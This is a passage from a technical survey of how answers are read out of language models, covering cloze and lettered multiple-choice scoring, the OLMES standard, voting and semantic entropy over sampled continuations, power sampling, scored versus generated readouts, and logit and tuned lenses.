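They then raised $M$ by listing the options in the prompt and adding solved examples. With the options shown and two examples, competition could have changed the instruction-tuned models' choices on at most 5% of questions in each of three tests. But more probability on the listed options did not always mean higher accuracy. OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model, both base models, were most accurate when the prompt left out the options, which also gave the lowest $M$. Across prompts on MMLU, the rank correlation between $M$ and accuracy was −0.84 for both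 models. It was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, both of which had further training.

Testing parts of the prompt separately suggests why. Without solved examples, showing the models the list of options but not the question raised the average $M$ on MMLU from 0% to 67%, while accuracy stayed near chance. Adding the question raised $M$ by about 3 points and accuracy by about 12. The list shows the model which strings are allowed, and the question helps it choose between them.

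PMI always raised accuracy when the options were hidden, but when they were shown it generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest tuned models. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend hiding the options and using PMI for base models, and showing lettered options without PMI for instruction-tuned ones. They had no closely matched pairs of base and tuned models, so they could not show that tuning caused the difference.

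### What OLMES standardised

Developers chose among these formats and rules themselves, often without saying which they had used. Gu and colleagues collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a harder school science test. One source, using cloze scoring, reported 59.4% for Llama2-13B and 60.2% for Llama3-8B, which makes them look about equally good. Another, using lettered scoring, reported 67.6% and 78.6%.

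OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, sets these choices for ten multiple-choice tests. It specifies the exact prompt wording, the questions to use, and five hand-picked examples for each test, with the right answers spread evenly across the letters. It puts a space before each letter in the list so that the letter is the same token the model produces after "Answer:".

For cloze scoring, it also sets one rule per test:

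- PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, whose answers often contain unusual phrases.
- The sum divided by the number of characters for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA and Social IQa.
- The plain sum for BoolQ and WinoGrande.

BoolQ's only answers are "yes" and "no", so it needs no correction for length. Dividing by the number of characters still raised some models' scores slightly, but only because "yes" has one more letter than "no". Gu and colleagues compared the rule they chose for each test with the rule that worked best for each model, and the average difference was at most 1.1 points.

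OLMES also requires testers to run both cloze and lettered scoring and report the higher result. Small base models often score near chance with letters but clearly above it with cloze scoring. Large models can score much lower with cloze scoring than with letters. Llama3-70B, for example, scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424 through its training and found that its lettered score on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already rising. A lettered score at chance may therefore mean only that a model has not yet learned to use the format.

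Taking the higher result makes models harder to compare, because their scores can come from different readouts. On ARC-Challenge, OLMES reports 54.2% for Llama2-7B from cloze scoring and 67.3% for Llama2-13B from lettered scoring, a gap of 13.1 points. The gap was 6.3 points on a leaderboard that used cloze scoring for both. Some of the larger gap probably reflects the bigger model's ability to use letters rather than its knowledge of science.

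A test may also use different readouts for different models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, ranks answers by length-adjusted log-probability for open-weight models but uses written answers for closed ones, whose probabilities are not available. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, uses cloze scoring for base models and written answers for models that follow instructions. These choices are reasonable for each model, but likelihood scores and written answers can rank the same models differently, so differences between the two groups' scores may be partly due to the readout.

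### Results that change with the scoring rule

Qian and colleagues object that OLMES chose its settings by convention and by the accuracy they produce, rather than by how informative they are. They had in mind a developer who trains several small models on different collections of text, then uses the best collection for a large model. A good test for this purpose should give scores that rise as training continues, distinguish the models from random guessing, and rank them in a stable order. They compared test setups by these three criteria on 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, using 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish.

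In one case, the order of six Norwegian models under one setup was largely reversed under another. Kendall's τ, which measures the agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.6. Six models make 15 pairs, so 12 pairs were in opposite order under the two setups and 3 were in the same order. The model trained on a web collection called MADLAD-400 came first under one setup and last under the other, so a developer's choice of training data could have depended on the setup.

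The difference between cloze and lettered scoring was not the only cause of the reversal. The first setup used cloze scoring, measured accuracy and didn't correct for length. The second used lettered scoring, measured the probability of the right answer and corrected for length by dividing by the number of characters. The setups also rescaled and averaged the tasks differently. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these five differences contributed.

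Qian and colleagues measured the effect of each choice by comparing setups that differed only in that choice. Among the 2-billion-parameter models, cloze scoring won 76% of its comparisons and lettered scoring won 20%. On three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, cloze scoring won 61% and lettered scoring 38%, and hybrid scoring did best for Norwegian. This fits the finding that models learn to use letters as they improve, although they call the change with size suggestive because it rests on only three larger models.

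The measure of success mattered even more than the format. For the small models, the probability of the right answer won 93% of its comparisons and accuracy won 6%. When the right answer becomes more probable, accuracy doesn't change until that answer overtakes the others. For the larger models, accuracy won 37%. These win rates show which setup is better for following training, but they don't show which one most accurately measures what a model knows.

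Scoring rules can also change the measured effect of an intervention on a single model. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. They compared SmolLM2-1.7B at 16 bits and at 4 bits on the same 2,000 items from HaluEval, where the model has to prefer a correct answer to a made-up one. The change in accuracy depended on how they scored it:

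| Scoring rule | Change after 4-bit compression |
|---|---|
| Cloze, mean per token | +9.8 points |
| Cloze, sum | +0.8 points |
| Lettered, original option order | −13.6 points |
| Lettered, averaged over two orders | −7.3 points |

All of these changes except the +0.8 were statistically significant. A researcher using only the first rule would report that compression made the model better at rejecting made-up answers, while one using only the third would report serious damage.

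Answer position is part of the explanation. The correct answer always comes first in HaluEval's original order, so a change in how often a model picks the first option looks like a change in accuracy. The smallest model in the study, SmolLM2-135M, scored 97.5% in the original order and 0.5% when Abbas and colleagues reversed it. Compression to 4 bits significantly changed the preference for the first option in all eight models tested, increasing it in five and decreasing it in three.

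But the position of the options doesn't fully explain why cloze and lettered scoring disagree. Across 64 measured changes, covering eight models, two levels of compression and four sets of questions, the two methods' results had a correlation of only 0.10, although measurement noise would have allowed about 0.77. Averaging the lettered results over every rotation of the options raised the correlation only to 0.13. The two versions of cloze scoring agreed much better, at 0.60 against a ceiling of 0.62, despite their disagreement about SmolLM2-1.7B. All eight models had fewer than 2 billion parameters and some were close to guessing, so larger models may be less sensitive to the scoring method. For small models, though, a gain or loss in accuracy from compression needs to appear under both cloze and lettered scoring before it is good evidence about the model.

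### Asking the model to judge an answer

All of these rules start from the probability of a string. A tester can instead show the model an answer and ask whether it is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, then showed it the question with that answer and read the probability it gave to the answer being true, which they call P(True).

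Competition between synonyms should affect P(True) much less. Kadavath and colleagues give "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" as two wordings of one answer. The two strings compete for probability, but a model can judge both to be true. On models with up to 52 billion parameters, P(True) helped separate right answers from wrong ones on general knowledge, arithmetic and programming tasks. It was well calibrated when the prompt contained solved examples, but less so without them. Judging was also harder when the answer was the model's own, because models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible. Showing the model several of its other attempts before it judged one improved the results.

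P(True) is usually read from the first token too, so it can fail in the same ways. Guo and colleagues found such a failure in the software library whose "True" score was no better than chance. On 500 MMLU questions, the most probable next token for Qwen3-14B was always an answer letter. In 129 cases it was C or D, although the prompt offered only "(A) True" and "(B) False", so in those cases at least the model was probably about to answer the original question instead of judging the proposed answer. Comparing "True" with "False" beat all fourteen of the library's default confidence scores that use a single answer on TriviaQA, but on MMLU it gave an average AUC of only 0.660 for the three Qwen3 models.

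*When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that, when the dataset, model and decoding setup were held fixed, answer strings with higher probability were often more likely to be correct. This pattern did not hold consistently across decoding methods or settings, so a method that produces more probable answers may not produce more accurate ones.

The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from research on grammar. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, begin with the example "The keys to the cabinet". A tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

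They ran both kinds of test on three Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words, judge whether a sentence was good English, and choose the better of two sentences. In the second task, for example, the choice was between "arrow" and "interview" as the thing an archer released. Direct probabilities gave the best results in nearly every case. Prompted answers agreed less with the direct probabilities as the task and wording moved further from next-word prediction.

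Hu and Levy conclude that a model can fail a prompted test and still have the knowledge, because it may have the right probabilities but be unable to report them. They compare this to the distinction linguists draw between competence, which is what a speaker knows, and performance, which is what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction doesn't apply to language models, since their behaviour directly reflects their competence and extra time or resources would not help them. Hu and Levy reply that solved examples or written reasoning can correct a model's errors, which suggests that the first prompt did not show everything the model could do. Their prompts contained no examples and their models are now old, so the size of the gap may differ in current systems.

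Later work suggests that more accurate prompted answers still would not replace probability measurements. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found high accuracy with both methods, but no evidence that a model's prompted answers predicted its own string probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. A model can therefore judge a sentence correctly without reporting anything specific to its own probabilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) suggests that prompts may test something like comprehension and probabilities something like production, and that researchers need both.

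Direct probabilities are not a neutral standard either. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) disputes the idea that they reveal a model's knowledge of grammar. For factual questions, as with the knuckle prompts, none of the three scoring rules can show whether an answer is probable because the model treats it as true or only because people often write it. Asking the model to judge the claim at least makes truth part of the question, although the judgment is still a prediction about text.

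## Reading the answer from whole continuations

The readouts covered so far start from a token or a string that the tester chose in advance. Often the model writes something else before its answer, such as a greeting or the steps of a calculation. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) found that one model with 7 billion parameters wrote an average of 600 tokens per reply on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. To read an answer that comes after the working, a tester lets the model write up to a length limit and then uses a rule to extract the answer from the text. Both the limit and the rule can change the score.

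### Three quantities that can disagree

Call a complete continuation $x$ and the answer it ends in $A(x)$. For a question $q$, "the model's answer" could mean the answer at the end of the single most probable continuation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x P(x \mid q)$$

It could also mean the answer $y$ with the highest total probability, summed over every continuation that ends in it:

$$P(y \mid q) = \sum_{x:\, A(x) = y} P(x \mid q)$$

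Unless replies are very short, there are far too many possible continuations to search or add up. Testers therefore sample $N$ continuations and use the share that end in $y$ to estimate the summed probability. The estimate tends to get more accurate as $N$ grows.

Suppose a model's first token is either a, with probability 0.4, or b, with probability 0.6. Only one continuation can follow a, but three equally likely continuations can follow b, so each complete text that starts with b has a probability of 0.2.

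| What the tester compares | If b's three texts give the same answer | If they give three different answers |
|---|---|---|
| First tokens | b wins, 0.60 to 0.40 | b wins, 0.60 to 0.40 |
| Complete continuations | a wins, 0.40 to 0.20 | a wins, 0.40 to 0.20 |
| Answers, summed over continuations | b wins, 0.60 to 0.40 | a wins, 0.40 to 0.20 |

The last row depends on which texts count as the same answer. If b's three texts end in "12", "twelve" and "a dozen", a program that compares strings will count three answers and choose a, while a person would count one and choose b.

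### Voting over sampled answers

Majority voting picks the most common answer among several sampled continuations. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced it for written reasoning in 2022 under the name self-consistency. The vote counts only the final answer of each solution and ignores the reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early result for Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 56.5% with one solution per problem and 74.4% with a vote over 40 solutions.

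The right answer can win with less than half the votes. An answer with a probability of 0.3 beats ten wrong answers with probabilities of 0.07 each, even though the model is wrong 70% of the time.

The guide also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, but this is true only when the most probable answer is right. Suppose b's three texts in the invented example agree. Their answer wins a vote of five samples 68% of the time and a vote of 25 samples 85% of the time. If a's answer is the right one, voting lowers the chance of getting it from 40% with one sample to 32% with five and 15% with 25. A test usually contains some questions where the most probable answer is right and some where it is wrong. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work showing that accuracy on such a mixture does not always rise with more samples.

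On hard questions, voting can hurt more often than it helps. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Total accuracy need not fall nearly as much, because the gains on the remaining questions can be larger. The study also used agreement among the samples to predict when to trust the vote, but this changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always voting over 64 samples.

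Agreement among a model's answers is good evidence only if its wrong answers tend to differ. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same weights. Each model answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched was 0.51 with reasoning and 0.38 without on MATH500, and 0.77 with reasoning and 0.65 without on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, which covered five tests and two model sizes.

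This did not make voting less useful overall, because reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. But when a reasoning model gets a question wrong, its samples are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

Giving more weight to samples that look more confident did not solve the problem. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods with eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a higher log-probability for the answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and wrong answers when it was on, so checking this confidence signal in one mode would mislead a tester about the other.

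Overall accuracy can hide how a new method changes the answers. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore separately counts "rescues", which replace a wrong majority answer with a right one, and "regressions", which replace a right one with a wrong one. A method with 50 rescues and 45 regressions gains as much accuracy as one with five rescues and no regressions, but it is much less safe to rely on for any one question.

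### Grouping answers by meaning

Numbers and option letters are easy to count. Sentences are harder, because two samples can give the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used to detect made-up answers in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, first sorts the samples into groups with the same meaning. Another language model usually does the sorting, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The tester then adds up the probability in each group $C$ and measures how spread out the groups are:

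$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_C P(C \mid q) \ln P(C \mid q)$$

If the model's probabilities are not available, we can use each group's share of the samples instead. In the invented example, the four complete texts have an entropy of 1.33. If b's three texts mean the same thing, there are two groups and the semantic entropy is 0.67. If they all mean different things, the semantic entropy is also 1.33. Ordinary entropy cannot distinguish a model that is unsure of the answer from one that is unsure of the wording.

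Grouping also addresses the problem of synonyms splitting probability between them, which affects likelihood scores, because it counts "dog" and "puppy" together. But the result depends on the grouping rule. A strict rule might separate "Paris" from "Paris, in France", and a loose one might merge two different dates.

Samples can agree in meaning and still be wrong, so a low semantic entropy doesn't show that an answer is right. Calibration describes whether a group's share of the samples matches its chance of being right. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues that took fifteen samples per question and separated the errors that every sample repeated from the rest. Semantic entropy detected the other errors well, with an AUC of 0.88, but its AUC on the repeated errors was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. It misses repeated errors by definition, because it is zero when a model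 always gives the same wrong answer.

### Sharpening whole sequences

Voting takes the model's distribution as it is. A tester can instead sharpen the distribution, so that probable texts come up more often. Lowering the temperature does this one token at a time. Power sampling does it to complete continuations. It raises each one's probability to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

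$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{P(x \mid q)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} P(x' \mid q)^\alpha}$$

Power sampling differs from sampling at a temperature of $1/\alpha$, although both raise every token's probability to the power $\alpha$. Temperature sampling rescales the probabilities at every token, while power sampling rescales them once, over all complete texts, as Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Power-SMC*.

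To see the effect on a single token, let $v$ be a candidate for the next token and $f$ any text that could follow it. A continuation made of $v$ and $f$ has probability $P(v)\,P(f \mid v)$. Raising this to the power $\alpha$ and adding up over every possible $f$ gives the weight of $v$ under power sampling:

$$\text{weight}(v) = P(v)^\alpha \, \zeta(v), \qquad \zeta(v) = \sum_f P(f \mid v)^\alpha$$

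Temperature sampling uses only $P(v)^\alpha$. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives this form and shows that the factor $\zeta(v)$ accounts for the whole difference between the two methods. This factor equals 1 if only one continuation can follow $v$, and it shrinks as the probability spreads over more continuations. The two methods agree at the last token because nothing can follow it.

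In the invented example with $\alpha = 2$, $\zeta(a)$ is 1 and $\zeta(b)$ is $3 \times (1/3)^2$, or 1/3.

| Method | Weight of a | Weight of b | Chance of starting with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.40 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Temperature of 1/2 | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 31% |
| Power sampling, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.4² × 1 = 0.16 | 0.6² × 1/3 = 0.12 | 57% |

With $\alpha = 4$, the usual setting in experiments, $a$ is sampled 16% of the time at the matching temperature and 84% of the time under power sampling. Lowering the temperature moves the model towards the most probable first token, while power sampling moves it towards the most probable complete text.

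Nobody can compute the sum over all texts for a real model, so Karan and Du approximated power sampling by repeated revision. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after that position. It then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours more probable texts. It repeats the revision ten times for each block. They estimate that the whole process generates almost nine times as many tokens as writing one ordinary reply.

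They tested the method on MATH500, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For comparison, they trained each model on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
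| | Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| | GRPO training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| | Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| | GRPO training | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| | Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| | Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
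| | GRPO training | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics for the two Qwen models, and it beat GRPO on programming for all three models. Karan and Du conclude that base models can reason much better than ordinary sampling shows. They list Phi-3.5-mini-instruct among the base models, but it is instruction-tuned. Low temperature also accounts for much of the improvement, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500. For ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, Azizi and colleagues report 64.0%, while Karan and Du report 32.9%, perhaps because the two studies prompted the model or extracted its code differently. Most of the gain on that test disappears if it is measured from the higher figure.

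Azizi and colleagues later made the method much faster. They have the model write several candidate texts at once, and they regularly drop the ones with low weights and copy the ones with high weights. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 71.5% and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28 times as long for the revision method in their setup.

The gains may not come from power sampling itself. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that the existing programs do not get close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computing. In practice, the programs keep the most probable texts they happen to find. A much simpler method, which explicitly keeps the four most probable of sixteen partial texts after every 64 tokens, scored 70.0% on MATH500 with the base model Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6%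 for the faster power sampler.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved to 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 76.9% for the faster power sampler, but the base model collapsed into replies that were far too short. The sum rule for scoring offered answers has the same bias towards short texts. The earlier programs avoided the collapse only because they matched the power distribution inaccurately. So even if a tester could find the most probable continuation, it would not be a dependable answer for a base model.

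### When sharpening spoils the vote

Power sampling often improves single answers, but combining it with voting can fail, as the invented example shows. If b's three texts agree, b's answer wins an ordinary vote with 60%. Under power sampling with $\alpha = 2$, it gets only 43%, and a's answer wins. Power sampling favors texts that are individually more probable, so an answer spread over several texts can lose to an answer given by a single, more probable text.

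Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this effect in practice. They took eight ordinary samples per question from three models on three tests of mathematics, physics and programming. To imitate power sampling with $\alpha = 4$, they weighted each sample's vote by the cube of its probability. The weighted vote did worse than the plain vote in seven of the nine combinations. Nemotron-4B fell the furthest, from 34.1% to 15.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, which was below its single-sample score of 21.5%.

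The right answers' total probability can rise even as the vote gets worse. In one setting that Yang and colleagues examined, it rose from 0.433 to 0.464 on average, while the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong one fell from 0.132 to −0.072. Many studies of sampling report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right, which would have improved here.

They also found that the same $\alpha$ has very different effects on different questions. If two samples' log-probabilities differ by 0.1, a power of 3 makes one vote count 1.35 times as much as the other. If they differ by 5, which is common in long replies, one vote counts about 3 million times as much, so a single sample effectively decides the result. The experiment reweighted ordinary samples instead of drawing new ones from the power distribution, so part of the damage may come from having only eight samples.

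Their repair replaces each sample's probability with its rank among the samples for the same question. A rank $u$ close to 0 means that a sample is among the least probable, and the most probable one has a rank of 1. The weight grows with

$$g(u) = 1 - \left(1 - \min\left\{\frac{u}{0.75},\, 1\right\}\right)^2$$

which rises quickly for middling ranks and stays flat over the top quarter. With eight samples and their settings, the top votes count only about one and a half times as much as the lowest. The repaired vote beat the plain vote in five of the nine combinations, tied in one and lost in three, with differences between −1.0 and +1.5 points. The repair removes the large losses, but a plain vote does nearly as well and doesn't require access to probabilities.

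### Starting from a different first token

In the invented example, greedy decoding starts with b and never finds the text that starts with a. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou, 2024) examined such alternative starts by taking several of the most probable first tokens and continuing greedily from each. With the top token, base models often gave a wrong answer immediately. Some of the other first tokens led to step-by-step reasoning and the right answer, although the prompt didn't ask for reasoning or include examples of it.

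In the replies with reasoning, the final answer also tended to have a larger lead in probability over the runner-up, so a program could use this lead to choose between replies without knowing the right answer. The finding suggested that some failures of base models came from greedy decoding, whereas many researchers at the time thought a model needed worked examples or special instructions to reason this way.

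Chat models that already begin by writing out their working have less to gain from this, as the test of Gemma4-31B-it showed. The choices that matter can come much later in the text. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, looked for these choices at positions where the entropy of the next token suddenly rises, meaning that several continuations have become plausible. They cut MATH500 solutions at such positions and rewrote the rest sixteen times from each cut. The number of distinct final answers was 63% of the number of rewrites, compared with 47% at positions where the entropy had hardly risen.

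Zhou and colleagues changed Karan and Du's program to revise texts from these positions instead of random ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 67.4% to 71.9%, averaged over eight runs. A single solution therefore depends on a few early or uncertain choices, and sampling again from those points can show whether the model would have reached another answer.

### Scoring before and after a rationale

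Written reasoning does not always improve an answer. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), who work for the company Amity, studied models that predict whether a shopper will do something, such as use a coupon. They checked the predictions against what real customers did.

In the scored version, the prompt asked for YES or NO, and the score was the probability of "YES" as the first token divided by the total for "YES" and "NO". In the generated version, the model first wrote two to four sentences of reasoning in the shopper's voice, then received the same request for YES or NO, and the score was computed the same way. The weights and the facts in the prompt stayed the same in each comparison, so any difference came from the reasoning.

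The table gives the AUC for some of the models, all built on Qwen3.5-27B:

| Task | Training | Scored at once | Scored after a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery coupons, Southeast Asia | None for this kind of task | 0.591 | 0.613 |
| | Decisions without rationales | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| | Decisions with rationales | 0.721 | 0.584 |
| Grocery campaigns, United States | None for this kind of task | 0.786 | 0.747 |
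| | Decisions from the same task | 0.808 | 0.778 |
| | Decisions with rationales | 0.790 | 0.698 |

Scoring at once ranked the customers better in 12 of 13 comparisons, all except the one with the untuned model on the first task. One comparison used GPT-5.5, which did not return token probabilities, so that comparison used the numbers the model stated before and after an explanation. The comparisons also share models and customers, so the 12-to-1 result is weaker evidence than 13 independent tests would give.

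Models trained to write rationales lost the most from writing them, probably because the rationales usually left out the most useful fact. For the grocery coupons, that fact was how often the customer had used coupons before. Only 17% of the rationales mentioned it, and many of the others gave plausible reasons about prices. The rationale-trained model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with past coupon use when read immediately and 0.31 when read after a rationale. On a third task, putting an empty reasoning block before the answer barely changed the AUC, so the loss came from the content of the rationales, not their format.

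Scoring the answer immediately was not better in every way. One model trained on decisions gave "YES" an average probability of 76% for the grocery coupons, although only 20% of the customers used them. It ranked the customers well, but counting every probability above 50% as a yes would have given several times the actual number of buyers. When the model wrote a rationale first, the average was 21%. When it was asked to state a probability as a number before anything else, the average was 22%, and the AUC was nearly the same as with immediate scoring (0.689 compared with 0.697).

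These results come only from retail predictions, where the answer depends on weighing many weak clues and no series of steps leads to it. In mathematics, each written step gives the model something it needs for the next. Evidence that reasoning helps in one kind of task is therefore poor evidence that it will help in the other.

### Revealing an answer or computing one

If a model gives the right answer only after a long continuation, it may have had the answer all along or worked it out while writing. For a problem such as 347 × 28, it is usually more plausible that the model worked it out, because the weights need to contain a method for multiplying but not this particular product. Karan and Du's power sampling uses only the base model's probabilities, so their results show that the base model could produce correct solutions without further training, but not that the answers were present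 before it wrote the solutions.

Simple factual questions are more informative, since there is little to work out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question, without reasoning. They then asked about the fact without the article. By this measure, the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall without it.

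This is good evidence that reasoning often brings out something the model already had, but the test makes the gap between stored and known facts look larger than a simpler test might. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two prompts, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly, including two that asked for the fact in reverse. A fact could therefore count as unknown because the model failed one awkwardly worded question, even if the model would recall it in most conversations.

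Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated how reasoning helps with questions that require no derivation. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set. Writing the phrase only once helped less. The filler contains no information about the answers, so the improvement must come largely from the extra computation the model does while processing it. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

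The content of the reasoning also helped. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. This worked better than filler of similar length. For example, the model named the wrong person when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly when given the first nine kings from its own reasoning. The list made it easier to retrieve an answer already stored in the weights.

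So a continuation can reveal what a model knows and help compute the answer at the same time. The name of the king came from training, but the model could produce it only with the help of text it had just written. Hongler and colleagues would call such a fact implicit knowledge. The model would not give it to a user who asked for a quick answer. A tester can learn more by comparing the reply with and without reasoning, replacing the reasoning with filler, or stopping the reasoning early and asking for the answer.

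Reasoning can also fail to bring out a stored fact. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. It concluded that the models do not use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that further training can improve this. A wrong answer after reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

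The text a model writes before its answer can also lead it away from the right one. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of the model with web search to check the factual claims in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the claims were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this gap arises because the model makes more false claims and gives more wrong answers on hard questions, but a smaller difference remained when they compared different replies to the same question. Some of these wrong answers probably come from an error earlier in the text, which another sample from the same model may avoid.

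## Decoding the middle layers into words

All the readouts so far use the output of the model's last layer. Because the hidden state is a running sum, a tester can also decode it partway through the layers. This could recover an answer that the model computes early and later overrides. But a hidden state from the middle layers is not yet a prediction, so each method needs a decoder to turn it into words, and the decoder can introduce errors of its own.

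### The logit lens

The logit lens uses the model's own output step as the decoder. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it for GPT-2 in 2020. It has four steps:

1. Take the hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and one token position.
2. Normalise it, which rescales its numbers in the same way as the model does before its output step.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one logit per token.
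4. Apply the softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.

$$P_\ell = \text{softmax}\left(\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\, W_U\right)$$

The full model does the same with the hidden state at the last layer $L$, which also contains what the layers after $\ell$ added. The logit lens therefore shows what the model would predict if those layers added nothing.

In GPT-2, the decoded predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one. Decoding works less well in other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 on a sample text. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top decoded token was often the one the model had just read rather than a plausible next one.

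The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens, whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many positions and compared them with the final layer's averages, using a measure that is 0 when the two match. The difference was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other. A middle layer that seems to favour "Yes" may do so for every question, so a tester should check the same layer on unrelated prompts.

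### The tuned lens

The later layers usually add something even on average, so leaving them out shifts every prediction. Layers can also represent the same information along different directions, which the output matrix then misreads. The tuned lens corrects for both by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$P_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \text{softmax}\left(\text{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\, W_U\right)$$

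Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, not the model itself, to make the decoded probabilities match the final layer's as closely as possible on ordinary text. Belrose and colleagues found that this training greatly reduced the bias and made the decoded predictions more accurate at every depth. On conversations, a lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B worked about as well for Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna.

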